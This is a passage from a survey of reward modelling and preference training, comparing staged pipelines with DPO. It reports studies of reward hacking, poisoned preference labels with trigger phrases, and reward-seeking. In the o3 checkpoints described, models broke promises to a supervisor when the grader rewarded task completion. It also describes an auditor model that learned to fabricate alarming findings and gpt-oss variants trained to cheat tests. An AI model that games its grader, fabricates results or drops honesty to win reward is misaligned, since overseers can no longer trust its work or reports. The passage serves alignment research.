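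The experiment does not compare the staged pipeline with direct training either, because Liang and colleagues' baselines all used a reward model. Each ARES attack comes with a safe answer and a harmful one, which is the format DPO needs. A developer could attack a DPO policy, add these pairs to its preference data and train it again. The search could no longer find errors that occur only in the reward model, but it is unclear how much less safe the resulting policy would be.

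### Repairing a reward written as a program

Errors are easier to isolate in a programmatic reward. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui et al., 2026) tests a reward for language models that search a collection of documents and answer with citations. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for the answer, its evidence, the number of searches and various violations.

Their audit takes a recorded run, changes one thing, and recalculates the reward. It tries three edits:

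- deleting the searches but keeping the answer and its citations;
- replacing a citation with one to a passage that does not exist;
- replacing a citation with one to a real passage that the model never retrieved.

An edit succeeds if the dishonest version gets at least as high a reward as the original. On 593 questions, the first two edits never succeeded. Citing an unretrieved passage succeeded in 4.3% of cases, or 6.7% when the auditor picked the highest-scoring of up to eight such edits.

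The reward already penalized this violation, but only by about 0.08, and the edit could still raise the total by as much as 0.81. An extra penalty of 1.2 outweighed every gain the auditors found, so the success rate fell to zero. A learned reward model has no separate term for each violation, so its developer can't guarantee such a result, even for a fixed set of attacks. The developer has to retrain the model, test it again, and check that nothing else has got worse.

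Adding more penalties did not always help. Under a broader reward with several extra checks, 3.4% of these edits still succeeded. In one case, replacing a citation gained 0.81 under the original reward. The new penalty of 1.2 would have turned that into a loss of 0.39, but the replacement also removed a separate 0.8 penalty, which the original citation had incurred because it did not match the benchmark's list of correct evidence. The dishonest version therefore scored 0.41 higher than the original. The broader reward also penalised about a quarter of the runs that had followed all the basic rules.

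The repair had a much less certain effect on training. Liu and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one with the extra penalty and one without. Only 18 of the 58,368 runs generated with the repaired reward contained the violation. The penalty had no effect in some of those cases, because the training method, GRPO, compares each run with the others in a group of eight on the same question. If one run in the group incurs the penalty of 1.2, its reward relative to the group average falls by 1.05 and that of each other run rises by 0.15. If all eight incur it, the average also falls by 1.2 and the penalty cancels. The 18 violations fell into seven groups, and the penalty cancelled in two of them.

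The policy trained on the repaired reward had better citations than the policy trained on the unrepaired one, with precision up by 2.0 points on average and unsupported citations down by 1.7. Its answers met the researchers' standard for being no less accurate on two of three benchmarks. The repair could not reduce the targeted violation in the tests, because the other policy never committed it there. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the better citations, since there was only one training run for each reward and the penalty changed the updates in only five groups.

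An auditor may easily exploit an error that a policy rarely encounters, and a policy can also find errors that the developers did not anticipate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When each investigation was rewarded on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. The reward was more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. Training also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms low.

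### Preference labels that someone has poisoned

Errors in a reward can also be deliberate. An attacker who can submit or alter preference labels might mark harmful responses as preferred, perhaps only for prompts that contain a certain phrase. When the two pipelines are equivalent, the same poisoned labels lead to the same policy in both. Both losses treat false labels like true ones, so neither protects against the attack.

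The staged pipeline gives the developer another chance to notice corrupted preference labels. *SAFER* reports that flipping a carefully chosen 5% of training labels lowered a reward model's safety score by about 20 points, a drop that a safety test would reveal before any policy existed. With DPO, the damage first appears in the policy, unless the developer also trains a reward model for auditing. But the experiment trained no policies, so it does not show which pipeline the flipped labels would harm more. A search for errors in the reward model could also miss poisoning that depends on a phrase it never tries.

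### A policy that pursues the score

The most serious safety objection to training against a grader applies even when all its scores are right. A policy that receives millions of scores from the same grader may learn to predict them and aim for high ones instead of doing what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

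Red-teaming the reward cannot reveal whether a policy is reward-seeking or well-intentioned. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of policy act alike and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. They may act differently once they believe that nobody is grading them, or that the grader rewards something else.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models were taught about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

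The opposing preferences matter because a model that learns only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

For a style $f$, let $R_1$ be the share of programs that use it when the grader is said to prefer it, and $R_2$ the share when the grader is said to prefer the alternative. The measure is

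$$\Delta_f=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

The next tests used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as the run went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between users and an invented EU law, the results changed comparatively little.

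Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
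| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version already broke the promise in most cases before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. The 9% is more worrying because it suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward.

These results are mostly limited to coding, where models receive intense training and the signs of grading are clear. The trend also varied between evaluations. OpenAI does not release models in this state, and safety training might change the result. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one side for other reasons.

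*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project published on LessWrong, applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. One small failed replication does not overturn the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seeking.

Red-teaming a reward might still help indirectly. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. If exploiting errors teaches a model to attend to its grader, removing the errors beforehand may reduce reward-seeking. However, these versions were trained to cheat on purpose, so the result does not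 show how much removing errors would reduce reward-seeking in ordinary training.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

Reward-seeking is one of many traits that training could spread without anyone intending it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for this. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows a trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies the response's probability. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, so the average level of the trait changes by

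$$\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

A trait becomes more common in a model's responses if the responses that gain probability during training tend to have it, whether or not it helped them earn their reward. Biologists describe the same effect with part of the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads through a population under natural selection.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones agree with the user. Overall, 60% of answers agree with the user. A training step that multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and every wrong one by 0.8 raises this to 64%, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

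Soubki and colleagues tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint from a user, and the reward did not depend on whether the model followed it. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. The scorer made no errors, so red-teaming its scores would not have found the problem, which came from prompts where following the user was a good way to get the right answer.

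The formula closely matched the measured changes, but it is an accounting identity. It explains how a trait spread but cannot be used to predict the spread, because calculating $\omega$ requires the policy from after the training step.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to identify the pressures behind such changes. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers verified it across several models and kinds of reinforcement learning.

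*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to study one possible pressure toward reward-seeking, the variety of the training tasks. A trick for one type of task helps only on that type, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, if the training tasks are varied enough. If this is right, a narrower training run might explain why Olmo 3 did not show the effect, but the replication did not test that.

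### Whether direct training avoids the problem

The concern also applies to graders other than learned reward models. The invented documents for o3 described an automated code grader, and a policy could equally learn to get high scores from a model judge with a rubric. Replacing a reward model with an answer checker therefore doesn't remove the problem, because reinforcement learning still rewards whatever reasoning leads to a high score.

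DPO removes part of this pressure because it trains on existing responses, so the policy is never rewarded for acting on a guess about its grader. Reasoning about graders would become more common only if the preferred responses contained more of it than the rejected ones, or if the policy generalised towards it. Iterative DPO restores much of the pressure, because a scorer labels the policy's own responses in each round.

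Other traits can spread under either pipeline. Soubki and colleagues' formula applies to any training step that changes response probabilities, including a DPO update. If annotators tend to prefer answers that happen to be flattering, a policy trained directly on their choices can become more flattering.

Ordinary DPO therefore plausibly produces less reward-seeking than the staged pipeline, but the o3 experiments cannot confirm this because they compare stages of a single reinforcement learning run. A direct test would train one policy with each pipeline on the same preferences, give both policies the same contrasting documents, and measure which one follows the grader more.

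## Using one reward model for several policies

A developer who has audited and repaired a reward model can keep using it after finishing the first policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that developers use reward models throughout post-training, wherever an estimate of human preferences is useful.

| Reuse | What the developer does | What the scores must get right |
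|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | Samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score | Order of responses to one prompt |
| Labelling data | Scores pairs of responses so that a direct method can train on them | Order of responses to one prompt |
| Filtering data | Keeps examples that score above a cutoff | Level of scores across prompts |
| Training a successor | Optimises a new policy against the old reward model | Order, and size of the gaps |
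| Comparing policies | Averages each policy's scores on the same prompts | Size of the gaps |
| Scoring deployed outputs | Blocks responses that score below a cutoff | Level of scores across prompts |

Preference data leave an unknown constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt. This constant cancels when a developer compares two policies on the same prompts, but it matters when the developer applies one cutoff to every prompt. To set a meaningful cutoff, the developer also needs labels that mark individual responses as acceptable or unacceptable.

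The safety argument for reuse is mostly that it saves work. Finding and repairing errors in a reward model takes a lot of effort. If every later policy benefits from the repairs, the developer makes them only once, and each new policy starts with a better reward than the last. The argument assumes that the reward stays accurate when the policy changes. This may not hold for a learned reward, which is only an estimate fitted to particular responses, even though Ng and Russell called rewards transferable.

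### When the responses change

Suppose a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 95% of the time when the wrong answer is sloppy, but only 45% of the time when it is polished. If 90% of the old policy's wrong answers are sloppy and the rest are polished, the reward model's accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%. A stronger policy writes better, so 90% of its wrong answers are polished, and the same reward model's accuracy falls to 50%. This change in the mix of cases a model has to handle is called distribution shift.

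Suppose the old policy answers 50% of questions correctly and the new one 60%. If the developer samples two answers and keeps the one the reward model scores higher, the old policy's success rate rises to 70%, while the new policy's stays at 60%. Training the new policy on these scores could make it worse, because polished wrong answers beat right ones 55% of the time. The reward model would still be 90% accurate on a benchmark built from the old policy's answers.

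Collecting more labels on the first policy's responses, even without limit, may not make a reward model accurate for a later policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, its best fit depends on which responses it learns from.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the drop in accuracy in one case, treating the scores of ArmoRM, the open reward model with 19 named scores, as the true reward. A reward model trained on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs of these responses, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy to be trained, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Training the reward model on the policy's own responses raised its accuracy on the policy's pairs to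 66.0%. The shift in responses therefore seems to explain about 7 of the 17.5 points. The rest may arise because two responses from one policy are often similar, which makes them harder to rank.

A reward model can stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a policy with 1.7 billion parameters through 100 steps of reinforcement learning and checked 25,600 of its answers against an answer key. The reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one with probability 0.956, and its average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The reward therefore remained reliable on answers not used in calibration. But these questions had checkable answers, and a short run with one small policy is weak evidence that the reward would stay reliable for a successor built from another model.

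A developer who reuses a reward model has to keep checking it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between scorers, and responses that receive unusually high rewards but have weak independent support.

### Choosing responses and training policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether developers can use a benchmark to choose which reward model to reuse. The benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

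RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance in best-of-N selection well. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses per prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Across the reward models, the RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tests.

It predicted the results of training much less well. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the reward models. Its last two columns average different tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

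| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model in the last row was the best of the five on the benchmark and at selection, but training against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Training against the one in the second row, which scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, improved the policy by 6.1 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy and that its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

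The mismatch in lineage was small, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct differ only in the training they received after the same pretrained Llama model. All 17 reward models also used the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment did not test PPO across more distant model families. Shared lineage alone was not enough to improve the policy, as one Tülu-based reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

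Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe of a good reward model instead of the trained model. This weakens the safety argument, because the developer has to audit each retrained reward model again. Reward models inherit some of their values from pretraining, so one retrained from a new starting point can have different errors. The preference data carries over, including any examples added to repair earlier faults, but a direct method can use that data too. DPO on the Tülu preferences reached 60.3, about the same as PPO with the best-matched reward models.

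Ready-made reward models can still be useful for training. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), PPO with a ready-made 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 2.8% to 7.5%. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved maths performance nearly as much as training with a maths answer checker, and that its findings held across several reward models and model families. These gains do not show that a ready-made reward model works as well as one trained for the policy.

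### Why a more accurate reward can train a policy worse

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training does little to favour one over another. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the policy.

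Suppose a reward model scores poor answers 0, fair ones 0.60, good ones 0.98 and excellent ones 1. An old policy that writes poor and fair answers equally often gets a reward variance of 0.09. A new policy that writes good and excellent answers equally often gets a variance of only 0.0001. The reward model ranks both policies' answers correctly, but it gives the new policy a much weaker training signal.

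Razin and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training needs time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. In the example, $V$ is 900 times smaller for the new policy, so this minimum time is almost ten times longer if nothing else differs. The developer could increase $V$ by stretching the upper end of the reward scale, which would not change any ranking but would also strengthen the reward relative to the KL penalty.

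To test the theory, Razin and colleagues put several rewards on a common scale and then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on them. One was an artificial reward that kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses but reduced the gaps between their scores.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
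| Trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with reduced gaps between its scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass on UltraFeedback, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, at −0.51 with accuracy, and at 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to have low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is unlikely to be typical.

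Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows that the better choice of judge can change during training. A policy trained against a specially trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge.

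In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model increased the true reward most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest score on the original RewardBench, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Each policy increased its reward from that model the most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

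Best-of-N selection avoids the variance problem because it uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This helps explain why, in Malik and colleagues' experiments, benchmark accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N selection so much better than the results of training.

### A reward kept as a separate object

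*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes making the reward a lasting object that developers can inspect, edit and reuse with different models. It uses the term "Alignment Waste" for safety work that developers cannot transfer to a new model or correct without retraining. DPO is one of the paper's main examples because it puts preferences directly into the policy's weights.

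Malomgré and Simoens propose learning a reward from expert examples alone, without training a policy. An evaluator scores how closely behaviour resembles the examples, and a separate function turns that score into a reward, so developers can edit the function without retraining the evaluator. They also describe an "Alignment Flywheel", a repeating process in which software agents search for flaws, people or programs confirm them, and each correction must pass tests that check whether known good behaviour still earns its reward.

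This approach differs less from the staged pipeline than they suggest, since an ordinary reward model is also separate from the policy once its developers freeze it. A reward learned from expert examples also measures how closely a response resembles those examples, so a response better than any of them may score low.

The tests so far have been small simulations. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), Malomgré and Simoens corrected a learned reward over a grid of 8,000 points in space. At first, 4,927 points far from the expert's path wrongly received a reward. Twelve rounds of corrections removed all of these errors and preserved the reward at all 783 points near the path, but no policy was trained on the corrected reward. Malomgré and Simoens also simulated a filter for draft replies to patients. Two updates reduced the number of cases that needed human review from nine of 15 to none. The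 scorer was a simple stand-in, and they do not claim that it is clinically valid.

A later study, *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), trained simulated robots on a corrected reward. The original reward came from an evaluator described in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025). The evaluator consists of several networks that learn to compress and reconstruct expert states, and it gives a high reward to states they reconstruct well. Each correction lowers the reward around a flagged state by an amount proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from that state in the evaluator's internal representation and $\sigma$ sets the width. The reduction is 61% of its maximum at a distance of $\sigma$ and 14% at $2\sigma$.

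The robots received this reward on top of the ordinary reward for their task. Patching raised the average return from 3,974 to 4,816 for a four-legged robot called Ant. It raised returns by smaller amounts in two other environments and changed them little in the remaining two. Each method had only five runs, and the unpatched Ant returns had a standard deviation of 1,099, so the gains are uncertain.

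Patches did little to enforce safety rules that conflicted with the expert examples. In another version of the Ant task, they lowered the violation rate only from 88.4% to 80.2%, while the return rose from 2.89 to 5.22. Penalising violations directly at every step reduced the rate to below 2%, but returns fell to 1.72 or less, and under the strictest penalty the robot barely moved.

Malomgré and Simoens propose a version for language models but have not tested it. They suggest breaking text into features, for instance with sparse autoencoders, and building an editable reward on those features. The reward could then train a policy or remove bad lines of reasoning as a model writes. They say they do not know whether patching works with other kinds of reward model. All the patched policies in the robot benchmark were trained with the same learning algorithm, so the benchmark does not test reuse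 across very different policies.

Fixing a reward model does not fix the policies already trained on it. *PoEM* (2026) points out that developers have to rerun reinforcement learning from scratch whenever the reward model changes. A fix takes effect immediately only where the reward model scores outputs at the time of use, as in best-of-N selection or a deployed filter.

### What direct training can reuse

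A developer who uses DPO can train any number of policies on the same preference data, but the data contain responses from particular models. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the performance of direct methods such as DPO depends on how much those responses differ from what the new model would write. One remedy is to fine-tune the new model on the preferred responses first. Another is to replace the responses with the new model's own and have a reward model label them, but then the developer needs an explicit reward model.

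The developer can also collect new human labels. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) try to get more from each label by changing how responses are sampled. For some pairs, they draw one response from a version of the policy with its existing preferences strengthened and the other from a version with them weakened. In rounds of iterative DPO, this reduced labelling and computing costs by more than 40%, though the experiments used a public reward model instead of human annotators.

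Written rubrics are easier to reuse, because people can read and edit them and a new judge can apply them to any policy. However, another judge may interpret the same wording differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* therefore counts the judge's prompt, the thresholds and the method of combining scores as parts of the reward, and recommends that developers record versions of all of them.

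The implicit reward of a DPO policy can also score another policy's responses, but it is sensitive to wording, so it is risky to use with a new policy that phrases things differently.

Developers can also combine implicit rewards. Suppose two policies are optimal for the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$, and have log ratios $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. The optimal policy for the reward $w_1r_1+w_2r_2$ then satisfies

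$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+w_1\rho_1(x,y)+w_2\rho_2(x,y)-c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A developer with one policy trained for helpfulness and another for safety could use this to approximate a policy for a new balance of the two, without training it. *PoEM* applies the idea to policies trained by reinforcement learning, and finds that it can also approximate the policies for some rewards that are not weighted sums of the old ones. The algebra is the same for DPO policies that reach their optimum.

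### Shared errors

When several policies learn from one reward model, they can all learn its mistakes. *Where and What to Reward?* warns that training against reward models can amplify the social biases in their data.

Suppose a developer trains five policies, and each reward model has a 10% chance of a serious fault that passes to any policy trained with it. If each policy has its own reward model and the faults are independent, the chance that all five policies are faulty is one in 100,000. If they share one reward model, the chance is 10%. The expected number of faulty policies is 0.5 in both cases, but a fault in the shared reward model leaves the developer with no sound policy to use instead. Five DPO policies trained on the same flawed labels would have a similar problem.

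Sharing also makes comparisons between policies less reliable. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. A developer who uses an in-house reward model to compare a new policy with a competitor's may therefore slightly overrate their own.

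The risk is greater when the reward model that trained a policy also filters its outputs. Training makes the policy more likely to write responses that the reward model overrates, and the filter will let those responses through. A filter based on a different reward model could catch some of them, since the attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found for one reward model mostly failed against others.
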